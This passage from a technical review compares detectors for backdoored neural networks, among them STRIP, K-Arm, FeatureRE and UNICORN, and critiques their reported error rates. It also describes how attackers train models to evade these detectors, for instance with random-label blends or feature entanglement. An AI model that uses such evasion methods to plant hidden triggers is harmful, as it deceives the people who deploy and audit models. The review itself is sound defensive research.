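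Qiu and colleagues also found that the scores vary with the type of network. The highest REASR among their clean models was 58% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 but 9% for ResNet18 on traffic signs. The fixed threshold of 88% does not adjust for such differences, whereas the outlier test in the original paper compares neurons within the same model. The outlier test might have detected some of the trojans that the code missed, but probably not those whose scores were no higher than a clean model's.

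*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports many false alarms in spiking networks, which don't use ReLU. Their neurons communicate through brief pulses, and the paper attributes the false alarms to the lack of turn points.

### Triggers that work only on some images

ABS selects neurons by their smallest effect on any image. If a trigger works only on images of cats, the compromised neuron may have little effect on an image of a truck, and ABS will rank it low. The defender can instead examine each class separately, but then needs several images from every class.

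Liu and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 network with ten triggers, each of which made the network classify images of one class as the next class, such as cats as deer. The triggers worked on 93.7% of images on average. With five extra images per class for testing, ABS found nine of the ten trojans. It missed the one that turned horses into ships, whose reconstructed trigger had a REASR of 17%.

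The same procedure produced a REASR of 100% for the deer class in a clean model, and the trigger again resembled antlers. Searching for source-specific trojans leads to more false alarms because a natural feature that changes the label of images from just one class is easier to find than one that works on images from every class.

An attack that uses several triggers for the same target class also violates the assumptions of ABS. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) says ABS cannot detect such attacks. The published experiments do not show whether that is true when each trigger works by itself. If each trigger had its own compromised neuron, ABS might still find one of those neurons, and recovering a single working trigger would be enough to flag the model.

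## STRIP and the detection of triggered inputs at run time

STRIP tests inputs rather than models, so it can reveal a trojan only when an input with the trigger arrives. But it does not need to reconstruct the trigger, the step that causes many of the errors in Neural Cleanse, TABOR and ABS. Gao and colleagues instead blend other images into the input and rely on the trigger to keep the prediction stable.

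### From blended images to a verdict

The name stands for "strong intentional perturbation". For each incoming image, STRIP proceeds as follows:

1. It makes $N$ copies of the image and blends each with a different clean image, drawn at random from a small set that the user has kept. Each pixel of a blend is a weighted sum of the two originals.
2. The model calculates its class probabilities for every blend.
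3. STRIP calculates the Shannon entropy of each prediction, a measure of uncertainty, and averages the results.
4. If the average is at or below a threshold, STRIP flags the image.

In one demonstration, Gao and colleagues blended a handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the network's predictions varied widely. When they added a white square, the trigger for target class 7, to the same 8 and repeated the blends, the network predicted 7 every time.

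If the model gives blend $n$ the probabilities $p_{n,1}, \dots, p_{n,M}$ for its $M$ classes, the entropy of that blend and the average for the image are

$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}, \qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n .$$

The entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum of $\log_2 M$, or 3.32 for ten classes, when all classes are equally likely.

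Suppose a model has four classes. If it assigns a blend the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. If it assigns 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.97 × 0.044 + 3 × 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.24 bits. Entropy should be high for most blends of an ordinary image and low for most blends of a triggered image.

Gao and colleagues describe the entropy as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not how much its predictions differ between blends. If the model assigns four blends to four different classes, each with a probability of 0.97, the average entropy is only 0.24 bits, as low as for a triggered image. Calculating the entropy of the averaged probabilities would instead give 2 bits, the maximum for four classes. The published formula works because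 blending usually makes a model less sure as well as changing its prediction. It is less effective if the model remains confident about blended images.

### Setting the threshold

The user sets the threshold by running clean images through the same procedure, so they don't need other models for comparison. Gao and colleagues assume that the entropies of clean images follow a normal distribution. The user chooses a false rejection rate, and the threshold is the entropy below which that fraction of the distribution lies.

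Suppose the clean entropies have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so a false rejection rate of 1% puts the threshold at 1.5 − 2.33 × 0.3, or about 0.80. STRIP would accept an image with an average entropy of 1.75 and flag one with 0.24.

The assumption that clean entropies are normally distributed fails at very low false rejection rates. In one of the handwritten digit models, the clean entropies had a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074. A false rejection rate of 0.05% would require a negative threshold, but entropy cannot be negative. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, which introduced STRIP-ViTA, an extension of STRIP to text and audio. They sorted the entropies of 2,000 clean inputs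 and used the 20th lowest as the threshold for a false rejection rate of 1%. This makes no assumption about the distribution, but the threshold for a rate of 0.5% depends on only the ten lowest values.

Gao and colleagues conclude that a model very likely contains a trojan if STRIP flags an input. But a single flag is weak evidence if triggered inputs are rare. If 10 out of a million images carry the trigger and STRIP catches them all at a false rejection rate of 1%, only about one in a thousand flagged images has the trigger. Many flagged images all assigned to the same class would be much stronger evidence.

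### The image experiments of 2019

Gao and colleagues trained five trojaned models and tested each with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, using 100 blends per image. The white square trigger on the digit images covered nine pixels, while the heart trigger was as large as the whole image.

| Images | Trigger | Mean clean entropy | Threshold at 1% false rejection | False acceptance at 1% | False acceptance at 0.5% |
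|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | White square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% | – |
| Handwritten digits | Heart | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% | 0% |
| German traffic signs | Small pattern | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% | 0% |

At a false rejection rate of 1%, false acceptance was below 1% on average but not for the white square, although the paper states that it always is. For the white square, the false rejection rate had to rise to 3% before false acceptance fell to 0.75%. The digit networks also had by far the lowest entropies on clean images, which means they were confident about most blends. This leaves little room between the entropies of clean and triggered images, and may be why STRIP performed worst on digits.

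On CIFAR-10 with the small pattern, the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.029, while the highest of any triggered image was less than 0.00000001. If none of 2,000 triggered images is accepted as clean, the underlying false acceptance rate for that model is probably below 0.15% (one-sided 95% limit). But each row of the table describes only one model, so the experiments show little about how much the results vary between networks.

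Detection was slightly harder in a weaker network. In a shallow CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of about 70%, STRIP missed 0.6% of triggered images at a false rejection rate of 1%. Most of these did no harm, because the trigger had failed to make the network classify them as the target class.

STRIP also detected several attacks that defeat Neural Cleanse. One trigger was a cartoon of Hello Kitty, 70% transparent and spread over the whole image. The highest entropy of a triggered image was 0.0024 and the lowest of a clean image was 0.0035, so a threshold in that narrow gap would have separated the two groups without error. Gao and colleagues also planted ten triggers in one model, each for a different class. At a false rejection rate of 0.5%, no trigger had a false acceptance rate above 0.1%. With ten triggers for the same class, STRIP made no errors. STRIP compares each input with clean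 ones, so the number of infected classes matters less than it does for Neural Cleanse.

SentiNet, another run-time check, cuts out the part of an image that most affects the prediction and pastes it onto other images to see whether it changes their labels too. According to Gao and colleagues, this test is unreliable for large triggers because the cut-out covers too much of the other image.

The delay depends on the number of blends. On traffic signs, ten were enough to separate clean from triggered images completely. A user without triggered images can choose the number by adding blends until the standard deviation of the clean entropies levels off. Creating ten blends took 0.1 milliseconds and classifying them took about 6.0, compared with 4.63 milliseconds for an ordinary prediction. A system that waits for STRIP's result before acting therefore takes more than twice as long if it runs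 the prediction and the check in sequence. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but requires more hardware.

The images blended into an input can come from a different task. In the STRIP-ViTA study, Gao and colleagues blended traffic signs into inputs showing everyday objects, and vice versa, and detected every triggered image at a false rejection rate of 0%. The user still needs clean images from the actual task to set the threshold.

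In the same study, STRIP-ViTA did less well on a model trojaned by another team, the traffic sign network with a white square trigger that Wang and colleagues had published with Neural Cleanse. It missed 7.30% of triggered images at a false rejection rate of 3%, and 5.95% at a rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the trigger's lower success rate, which they measured at 97.44%, compared with 100% for their own image triggers. But triggers that failed to fool the network account for at most 2.56 percentage points of the 7.30%, so at least 4.74% of the triggered images both fooled the network and passed the check. The 2022 journal version accordingly limits the claim of error-free detection on images to attacks with a high success rate.

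### Text and speech

STRIP-ViTA perturbs text by replacing words, since text cannot be blended pixel by pixel. For each copy of an incoming text, it draws a clean text at random and ranks the words in it by TF-IDF, a standard score that is high for words that are frequent in that text but rare in others. It then replaces 70% of the words in the copy, chosen at random, with the top-ranked words. For speech, it adds another recording to the incoming one, much as it adds one image to another.

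For text, Gao and colleagues used film reviews, which the model sorted into positive and negative, and consumer complaints, which it sorted into ten categories. The triggers were seven words at fixed positions in the reviews and ten in the complaints. For speech, the model recognised the spoken digits from "zero" to "nine", and the trigger was a background noise. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that passed the check at four false rejection rates. An LSTM reads a text word by word, while a convolutional network slides small filters along the input.

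| Task | Network | 5% | 3% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, replacement words from both classes | LSTM | 6.50% | 10.3% | 24.0% | 32.6% |
| Reviews, replacement words from the opposite class | LSTM | 0.65% | 2.05% | 7.10% | 19.9% |
| Complaints | LSTM | 1.30% | 3.50% | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| Complaints | Convolutional | 0.05% | 0.15% | 6.10% | 13.1% |
| Spoken digits | Convolutional, on the sound wave | 4.05% | 5.30% | 7.10% | 9.85% |
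| Spoken digits | Convolutional, on a spectrogram | 4.65% | 5.45% | 7.80% | 9.35% |

The first two rows show the effect of a refinement for tasks with two classes. If the model classifies a review as negative, words from other negative reviews will hardly change that prediction, whether or not the review has a trigger. STRIP-ViTA therefore takes the replacement words only from positive reviews.

At a false rejection rate of 3%, the paper reports average false acceptance rates of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio. Both averages are more favourable than the detailed results. The text figure matches the mean of 2.05% and 0.15%, which leaves out the LSTM for complaints; the mean for all three models would be 1.9%. The audio figure covers only the network that works on the sound wave and excludes recordings in which the trigger had no effect. Excluding these recordings is reasonable because they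 do no harm, but the other network's rate is still 5.45% with the same exclusion.

The miss rates rise quickly when the user wants the check to reject fewer than 3% of legitimate inputs. When it rejected 1%, it missed between 6% and 20% of the triggered texts, whereas it missed no triggered images in most tests.

Replacing 70% of the words also damages the trigger. On average, about two of the seven trigger words in a review survive in each copy, so detection depends on the model responding to fragments of the trigger. This may explain why longer triggers were easier to detect in complaints. A one-word trigger survives in 30% of the copies, but at least one word of a ten-word trigger survives in about 97%. A one-word trigger was also a poor attack, succeeding 69.86% of the time, compared with 98.09% for a two-word trigger.

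STRIP-ViTA took about 4.2 times as long as an ordinary prediction for reviews, 1.4 times for complaints and 1.6 times for speech, with 20 altered copies per text and 10 per recording. The error rates in the table come from tests with 100 copies.

### Triggers that blending weakens

STRIP fails if blending removes the trigger's effect, and Gao and colleagues concede that this can happen with source-specific trojans. They trained a CIFAR-10 network so that a trigger made it classify images from seven classes as "horse" but had little effect on ships and trucks. The trigger worked on 98.20% of images from the seven classes, 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. When STRIP blends a triggered cat with a truck, the picture no longer clearly belongs to a class on which the trigger works, so the prediction may change as it would for a clean image.

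The entropies of clean and triggered images still had visibly different distributions. A defender who already had some triggered images could have used this difference, but a threshold set on clean images alone appears ineffective. Gao and colleagues reply that such trojans lie outside their threat model and are harder to plant in some settings. In federated learning, for example, many participants train a shared model on their own data, and an attacker can't manipulate images of classes that belong to other participants. This restriction helps little when an outside firm trains the whole model, which is the main scenario STRIP addresses.

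Newer triggers cause the same problem without being limited to certain classes. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) each introduce a detector and also test STRIP on a range of these triggers. *SCALE-UP* tests it on images, and *STEP* on a network that recognises 251 speakers by their voices. Both report the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

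| Inputs | Trigger | AUROC of STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed patch (BadNets) | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch that varies in position and appearance | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch planted only in images of the target class | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Universal adversarial perturbation over the whole image | 67.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Faint pattern that differs for every image | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 47.5% |
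| Speech | Environmental sound | 100.0% |
| Speech | Steady tone | 100.0% |
| Speech | Ultrasonic tone | 100.0% |
| Speech | Change to the sound spectrum | 91.6% |
| Speech | Musical effect on the whole recording | 88.4% |
| Speech | Emotional tone of voice | 76.6% |
| Speech | Echo of a particular room | 76.2% |

STRIP works almost perfectly on triggers that an attacker adds to an input, such as a patch or a tone, because these remain recognisable when the defender blends the input with another. A warp instead changes the shapes in the image itself, and overlaying a second, unwarped image makes that change hard to recognise. A pattern made for one image may also stop working once that image is blended with another.

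An AUROC of 76% is better than guessing but of little practical use. For the room echo, at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the detector would reject about 30% of clean recordings and accept about 30% of triggered ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues used only ten blends per recording, compared with 100 in the STRIP-ViTA detection tests. More blends might have helped slightly, but not if the model no longer responds to the trigger in any of them.

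### Ordinary inputs with stable predictions

Some clean inputs keep their prediction under heavy perturbation. In a complaints model with ten triggers for ten classes, a few clean texts had extremely low entropies. They did more harm by lowering the detection threshold than by being falsely rejected. If these texts are among the ten with the lowest entropies out of 2,000, a false rejection rate of 0.5% puts the threshold near zero, and triggered texts with entropies above it are accepted. For two of the triggers, the false acceptance rate was very high at false rejection rates of 0.5% and 1%. At a false rejection rate of 5%, it fell below 3% for all ten triggers.

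Gao and colleagues suggest that because such texts are rare, more test samples would solve the problem. More samples would give a more accurate estimate of how common the texts are, but if they make up 0.5% of all clean inputs, they will make up about 0.5% of a larger sample too.

When Guo, Li and colleagues brightened clean images and fed them to trojaned networks, the labels changed much less often in some classes than in others. A single threshold for all classes would therefore reject more clean images from the stable classes. A picture of a deer with prominent antlers might keep its label when blended with other images for the same reason that an antler-shaped trigger works on pictures of other animals.

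An adversarial patch should have a similar effect. If someone puts the toaster sticker in front of an untampered classifier, the prediction may well stay "toaster" in most blends. STRIP would correctly flag the input as an attack, but this would not mean that the model contains a trojan.

### Training a model to fool the test

An attacker who expects STRIP can train the model to make uncertain predictions on blends of triggered images. Gao and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. They added the trigger to 600 training images and labelled them with the target class, as usual. They then blended each triggered image with ten other images, gave every blend a random label, and added the blends to the training data. The trigger still worked on 99.95% of images, but the entropies of clean and triggered images were similar.

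The attack raised the entropies of clean images. They were always above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32, whereas in the ordinary CIFAR-10 models they averaged about 1 bit. They also no longer followed a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues therefore argue that a user who inspects the clean entropies would notice something wrong even before a triggered input arrives.

This reply works against the attack Gao and colleagues tested, which pushed the entropies much further than it needed to. An attacker could try to mix random and target labels so that clean and triggered images both have ordinary entropies, but they did not test this. A user with only one model also does not know exactly what its clean entropies should be, since the averages in the 2019 experiments ranged from about 0.2 to 1.1. *TED++* (2025), which presents a newer check on inputs, lists adaptive attacks of this kind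 as a weakness of STRIP.

### Later tests of prediction stability

SCALE-UP brightens the input image instead of blending it with other images. It multiplies all pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, caps the results at the maximum pixel value, and scores the input by the fraction of the five brightened images that keep the original label. Triggered images usually score higher than clean ones, so the method flags any image whose score exceeds a threshold. It needs only the predicted labels, whereas STRIP needs the probabilities, and it can work without clean images. If the user has a few clean images per class, SCALE-UP uses them to adjust the score for classes whose predictions are naturally stable.

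*TED++* points out that the cut-off limits how much the method can change an image. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel with a value of 0.2 reaches the maximum when multiplied by 5, and larger factors have no further effect. Brightening also fails if the model corrects for it. In the speech tests by Wang, Chen and colleagues, SCALE-UP raised the volume instead of the brightness and did no better than guessing, because the network first adjusted every recording to a standard volume. On another speech system without this adjustment, SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 98%.

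TeCo, another method from 2023, corrupts an input in several ways, such as with noise or blur, and gradually increases the severity. It flags the input if the prediction withstands some kinds of corruption much better than others. This description comes from *TimeGuard* (2026), which adapts the method to forecasting. In the speech tests, TeCo's average AUROC was only 22.8%, far below the 50% of guessing, because it tended to rate clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. The score was therefore informative, but a defender without triggered recordings could not have known that it was reversed.

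These results led Wang, Chen and colleagues to look for two opposite signs in STEP. A tone survives mixing with another voice, so the prediction is too stable. A room echo may not survive mixing, but it also stops working when the acoustics change slightly, so the prediction is too fragile. STEP tests for both:

1. It mixes the recording with other voices at three strengths, five times each, and notes how often the predicted label changes.
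2. It applies 11 mild distortions that leave the speech recognisable, such as noise, an echo or a small change of speed, and notes which of them change the label.
3. Two anomaly detectors, trained only on clean recordings, score how unusual each set of results is.
4. It combines the scores, giving more weight to the one that varies less among clean recordings, and flags the input if the result exceeds a threshold.

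Over the seven speech triggers in the table above, STEP had an average AUROC of 97.9%, and STRIP 90.4%. STEP improved on STRIP most for the room echo, where STEP's AUROC was 95.7%, and for the emotional tone of voice, where it was 97.7%. STEP reached 97.5% on a network of the same design that recognises spoken commands, but only about 92% on two networks of other designs for that task. Wang, Chen and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data, much more than most attackers would, so the results may not apply to weaker trojans. STEP also requires 26 extra predictions per recording.

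Other detectors perturb the model or look inside it instead of changing the input. IBD-PSC (2024) enlarges some parameters in the network's later layers and flags inputs whose prediction hardly changes. TED follows an input from layer to layer and checks whether its nearest neighbours among the clean examples change in an unusual way. *TED++* describes these two as the most effective checks on inputs to date. Both need access to the network's inner workings, so a customer who uses a model through an online service can't apply them.

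The stability test is harder to apply to models that produce more than one label. For object detectors, which mark several things in a scene, the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes versions of STRIP that check whether the same detections persist under noise or overlays. For models that label every pixel of an image, *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) calculated a separate entropy for each pixel and compared 250 clean with 250 triggered images, but found the test ineffective. For diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many small steps, *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) looks for instability rather than stability as the sign of a trigger. The model's noise estimates change little from one step to the next with a clean prompt, but a trigger makes them jump suddenly as the model shifts towards the attacker's image.

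## Later detectors for image models

Most scanners that appeared after 2019 still reconstruct triggers, but each changes a weak part of the original designs, such as the search through every class or the assumption that a trigger is a small patch. A few detectors instead generate ordinary adversarial perturbations and use the model's response to them as evidence of whether it has a trojan.

### Searching fewer classes

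Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, or one per pair of classes to find source-specific trojans. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, report that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a model with 23 classes within 15 hours. It can save time by dropping the less promising classes after a few steps, but it sometimes drops the target class, whose trigger may shrink only in later steps. ABS can also rule out the right candidate early, because it reconstructs triggers only for the ten top-ranked neurons. In one trojaned network, the compromised neuron ranked 134th.

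Shen and colleagues designed K-Arm so that it can return to a class it has neglected. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, the problem of dividing a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each class and each ordered pair of classes is an "arm", so a model with $N$ classes has $N + N(N-1) = N^2$ arms. A scan proceeds as follows:

1. K-Arm runs the model on clean images and keeps a class only if its output ranks in the top quarter for at least 65% of them. During poisoning, the model sees many images of other classes with the target label, so it tends to give the target class a high output even without the trigger. For pairs, the requirement is 90% of the source class's images.
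2. The optimiser works on each remaining arm for two rounds. In each round, it looks for a trigger that is smaller than the last one and still works on at least 99% of images, and it gives up after ten passes through the data.
3. K-Arm then chooses one arm per round. It takes the arm with the highest priority 70% of the time and a random arm otherwise.
4. The scan ends when a trigger is small enough or the time runs out. K-Arm flags the model if the smallest mask has an L1 norm below a fixed threshold, which was 300 for the TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet.

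The priority of an arm $l$ depends on how fast its trigger has shrunk and how small it is now:

$$A(l) = \frac{\lVert M_1(l)\rVert_1 - \lVert M(l)\rVert_1}{T(l)} + \frac{\beta}{\lVert M(l)\rVert_1}, \qquad \beta = 10^5 .$$

$M_1$ is the first mask that worked, $M$ is the current mask and $T$ is the time spent on the arm. The paper prints the first difference with its terms reversed, which would favour triggers that shrink slowly, but its explanation makes the intended order clear. Suppose that in ten seconds one trigger shrinks from 2,000 to 1,000 and another from 1,000 to 800. Their priorities are 100 + 100 = 200 and 20 + 125 = 145, so K-Arm continues with the first trigger although it is still larger. As the triggers get smaller, the second term dominates.

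K-Arm uses a fixed threshold instead of Neural Cleanse's outlier test, so it doesn't need a typical mask size for comparison, but the threshold has to suit the images. Shen and colleagues tested their settings on 40 TrojAI models they knew to be clean or trojaned, but a user with an unfamiliar task may have no such models.

The main evaluation used 3,231 models from the first four rounds of TrojAI. These models classify artificial traffic signs in front of street scenes. The table shows the share of models that each method classified correctly. The results in the last column include the pre-screening in step 1 and a check for natural features.

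| Round | Neural Cleanse | ABS | TABOR | K-Arm, search only | K-Arm, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 67% | 80% | 90% | – |
| 2 | Too slow | 62% | 55% | 76% | 89% |
| 3 | Too slow | 71% | 60% | 79% | 91% |
| 4 | Too slow | 79% | 60% | 82% | 89% |

These percentages are hard to interpret because the paper gives no separate false alarm rate. About half of the competition's models were trojaned, and Shen and colleagues left out those with filter triggers, so most of the remaining models were clean. A program that called every model clean would be right more than half the time. ABS reached 79% in round 4 with an AUROC of only 55%, barely better than guessing. The full version of K-Arm had an AUROC between 89% and 91% in rounds 2 to 4, so it could separate trojaned from clean models. On the competition's hidden test models, which included filter triggers, its AUROC was 90% or 91%.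 It ranked first in two rounds and second in the other two.

The time savings were largest for models with many classes. Shen and colleagues scanned seven ImageNet networks trojaned with the Trojan Attack and seven clean ones. Pre-screening can cut the 1,000 classes to about 20. K-Arm classified all 14 networks correctly, in an average of 224 seconds each. ABS also classified all 14 correctly but took about 4,900 seconds, and Neural Cleanse took about 221,000 seconds, or two and a half days.

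An attacker can also train a model to evade pre-screening. Shen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with a penalty on the target class's output for clean images. A moderate penalty reduced K-Arm's detection accuracy from 100% to 70%, and a stronger one reduced it to 40%. The models' accuracy also fell, from 80.0% to 71.4% with the moderate penalty and 65.5% with the stronger one, which a buyer might notice. The search itself also has limits, since the target class ended up with the smallest trigger in about 90% of trojaned models, in samples of 100 per round.

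### Scanning without clean data

Clean images can be hard to obtain, for example when a model works on medical scans. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) instead uses an optimiser to make artificial images for every class, much as in the Trojan Attack.

Instead of running a separate search for each class, DeepInspect trains one generator, a neural network that produces triggers for all of them. The generator $G$ receives random noise $z$ and a class $t$ and returns a perturbation $\Delta = G(z,t)$, which DeepInspect adds to the artificial images. Training minimises

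$$\ell\big(t, f(x+\Delta)\big) + \gamma_1 L_{\mathrm{GAN}} + \gamma_2 \max\big(0, \lVert\Delta\rVert_1 - \theta\big).$$

The first term rewards perturbations that change the image's predicted class to $t$. The second rewards images that the inspected model cannot distinguish from the originals, and the third penalises perturbations larger than $\theta$. Chen and colleagues set the weights so that the triggers work at least 95% of the time.

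DeepInspect then looks for a class with an unusually small perturbation. It uses a variant of the median test that estimates the spread only from the classes below the median. This works better than the original test when the distribution has a long tail of large perturbations, because the tail no longer affects the estimate. The cutoff is again 2.

Chen and colleagues describe the method as black-box because it needs only the model's confidence scores. But as with TABOR, a user without the weights would have to estimate the gradients from many queries.

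The DeepInspect paper tests its detector on five trojaned models for digits, traffic signs, ImageNet photographs and faces, and on clean counterparts. Averaged over ten runs, every trojaned model scored above 2 and every clean one scored below 2, so the paper reports no missed trojans and no false alarms. However, the ten runs used the same five trojaned models, and detecting all five is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 55% (one-sided 95% limit).

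When both methods used artificial images, DeepInspect detected white square triggers from 2 by 2 to 16 by 16 pixels on traffic signs, while Neural Cleanse missed three of the sizes. Chen and colleagues found the two methods about equally good with clean images, so DeepInspect's advantage is mainly that it tolerates poor data. DeepInspect's shared generator also makes it faster when there are many classes. It took longer than Neural Cleanse on digits and traffic signs, but was 5.3 times faster with 1,000 classes and 9.7 times faster with 2,622.

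The outlier test still fails if the attacker infects most classes. Chen and colleagues trained digit models in which one trigger led to a randomly chosen class from a set. DeepInspect detected the trojan when three or five of the ten classes were targets, but not when seven were.

*An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a trigger's pixels lie close together, which speeds up the search when the weights are unavailable. It also extends the method to cover filter triggers.

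### Triggers that are not patches

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) argue that filter and warp triggers, which no single mask and pattern can describe, still have a consistent effect inside the network. Their detector, FeatureRE, therefore looks for a pattern in the activations of the last convolutional layer, where the network has already turned the pixels into abstract features.

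If a trigger works on any image, the features that represent it must determine the output whatever the other features are. Write $a$ for the activations of an image, $m$ for a mask that selects a few neurons, and $t$ for the values that the trigger gives them. Triggered images then lie on or near the set

$$H = \{a : m \odot a = m \odot t\},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The selected neurons have fixed values in this set and all the others can vary, so Wang, Mei and colleagues call it a hyperplane. When they plotted the activations of CIFAR-10 networks with six kinds of trojan, most triggered images had similar values on the selected neurons, but clean images did not.

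FeatureRE has to find the neurons and a trigger that produces the right activations. It does this for each candidate class:

1. An image-to-image network transforms the clean images. It may change them only slightly, because a real attacker would want the trigger to go unnoticed.
2. FeatureRE averages the selected neurons' activations over the transformed images to obtain $t$. A penalty applies if these activations vary too much from image to image.
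3. It copies $t$ into the activations of clean images and runs the rest of the network to see whether the output changes to the candidate class.
4. The optimiser adjusts the image-to-image network and the mask in turn. The mask may cover at most 5% of the features.
5. FeatureRE flags the model if the copied activations lead to the candidate class in more than 80% of cases.

As with ABS, there may be no image that produces a given set of activations. FeatureRE avoids this problem by taking the activations from actual images.

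In *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), the same group generalised the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse. UNICORN first converts the image into another representation with a function $\varphi$, applies the mask and pattern there, and converts the result back:

$$x' = \varphi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\varphi(x) + m\odot t\big).$$

If $\varphi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the formula Neural Cleanse uses. For a filter or a warp, the optimiser searches for a representation in which the trigger is a small fixed change. Two networks learn $\varphi$ and its inverse, with a penalty if applying one after the other does not restore the image. The mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation, and the altered image must look similar to the original.

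UNICORN also combines the features that the trigger activates with the other features of a different image, and requires the trigger's features to determine the output. Without this rule, the search often finds changes that have little to do with the trojan. On one type of network, removing the rule reduced the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers from 94.25% to 64.56%. UNICORN flags a model if the trigger for any class works on more than 90% of images.

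The two studies report identical results for K-Arm, so they probably used the same CIFAR-10 models. The table combines their results and shows how many of 20 models each method flagged.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | ABS | K-Arm | FeatureRE | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 19 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Instagram filter | 2 | 13 | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 8 | 11 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
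| Different trigger for each image | – | 3 | 2 | 19 | – |
| Clean models | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All five methods do well on patches, but the newer ones handle filters and warps better. K-Arm's failures are unsurprising, since Shen and colleagues had excluded large triggers and filters from the method's scope. Wang, Mei and colleagues also tested FeatureRE on WaNet models for digits and traffic signs. Including these models, FeatureRE found 92 of 100 trojans.

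The evidence on false alarms is weaker. One false alarm among 20 clean models is compatible with a true rate of up to 22% (one-sided 95% limit), and testing more kinds of trojan against the same clean models does not narrow the range. A search that can change an image in more ways is also more likely to find an apparent trojan in a clean model. When Wang, Mei and colleagues allowed FeatureRE larger image changes, it detected all 20 trojans of one type instead of 19, but false alarms rose from one to three.

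UNICORN's best-known result is the average success rate of its reconstructed triggers, 95.60% over eight attacks and nine types of network. This is not a detection rate, because it shows that the search finds working triggers in trojaned models but not how often it finds them in clean ones. UNICORN's greater flexibility also makes a scan take 2.7 times as long as one with Neural Cleanse.

Neither method has to recover the attacker's exact trigger. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI study called GRASP, which found that a trojaned model's output often changes little when an input containing the trigger is slightly altered. In these models, an imprecise trigger works almost as well as the real one, so the optimiser has a wider range of working triggers to find.

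An attacker can try to break FeatureRE's assumption by training the network so that the trojan's features and the ordinary ones depend on each other. Wang, Mei and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, and the share of models that FeatureRE classified correctly fell from 98% to 65%. The attack lowered clean accuracy by 7 percentage points and trigger success by 6, but the trojan remained usable.

### Separating natural features from planted triggers

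Similar classes are usually easy to confuse in both directions, and K-Arm uses this to check for natural features. In one clean TrojAI model, a small pattern turned signs of class 4 into class 20, and an equally small one did the reverse. A planted trigger normally works in only one direction, because the attacker did not train the model to make the opposite mistake. K-Arm therefore searches in both directions and divides the priority of one by that of the other. A ratio far above 1 suggests a trojan. This step raised accuracy in rounds 2 to 4 from 75–80% to 89–91%.

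K-Arm applies this check only to pairs of classes. Shen and colleagues say that natural features rarely cause confusion in searches for triggers that work on every class, but the deer's antlers and Neural Cleanse's many false alarms on TinyImageNet suggest otherwise. The check may also miss natural patterns that work in only one direction.

BTI-DBF, a method from 2024, tries to set natural features aside before it looks for a trigger. *BAN* (2024), which presents a detector of its own based on adversarial noise in the neurons, describes how it works. BTI-DBF first searches for a mask $m$ that divides the network's features into two groups:

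$$\min_m\; \ell\big(f_L(g(x)\odot m),\, y\big) - \ell\big(f_L(g(x)\odot(1-m)),\, y\big).$$

Here $g(x)$ are the features of a clean image, $f_L$ is the last part of the network and $y$ is the correct class. The network should classify the image correctly from the features inside the mask and incorrectly from the rest. BTI-DBF treats the features inside the mask as benign and the rest as possibly containing the trojan. It then trains a generator to alter images so that their benign features stay nearly the same and the other features change as much as possible. If the network assigns most of the altered images to one class, that class is probably the target.

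This should exclude the antlers, which the network needs to recognise deer. But a mask of only ones also solves the formula, without separating any features. The network then keeps all its features in the first term and classifies normally, while in the second term it receives only zeros and fails. *BAN* shows that the optimiser tends towards such a mask, which leaves no suspicious features for the next step. Replacing the first step with *BAN*'s method of separating the features corrected the problem in its tests.

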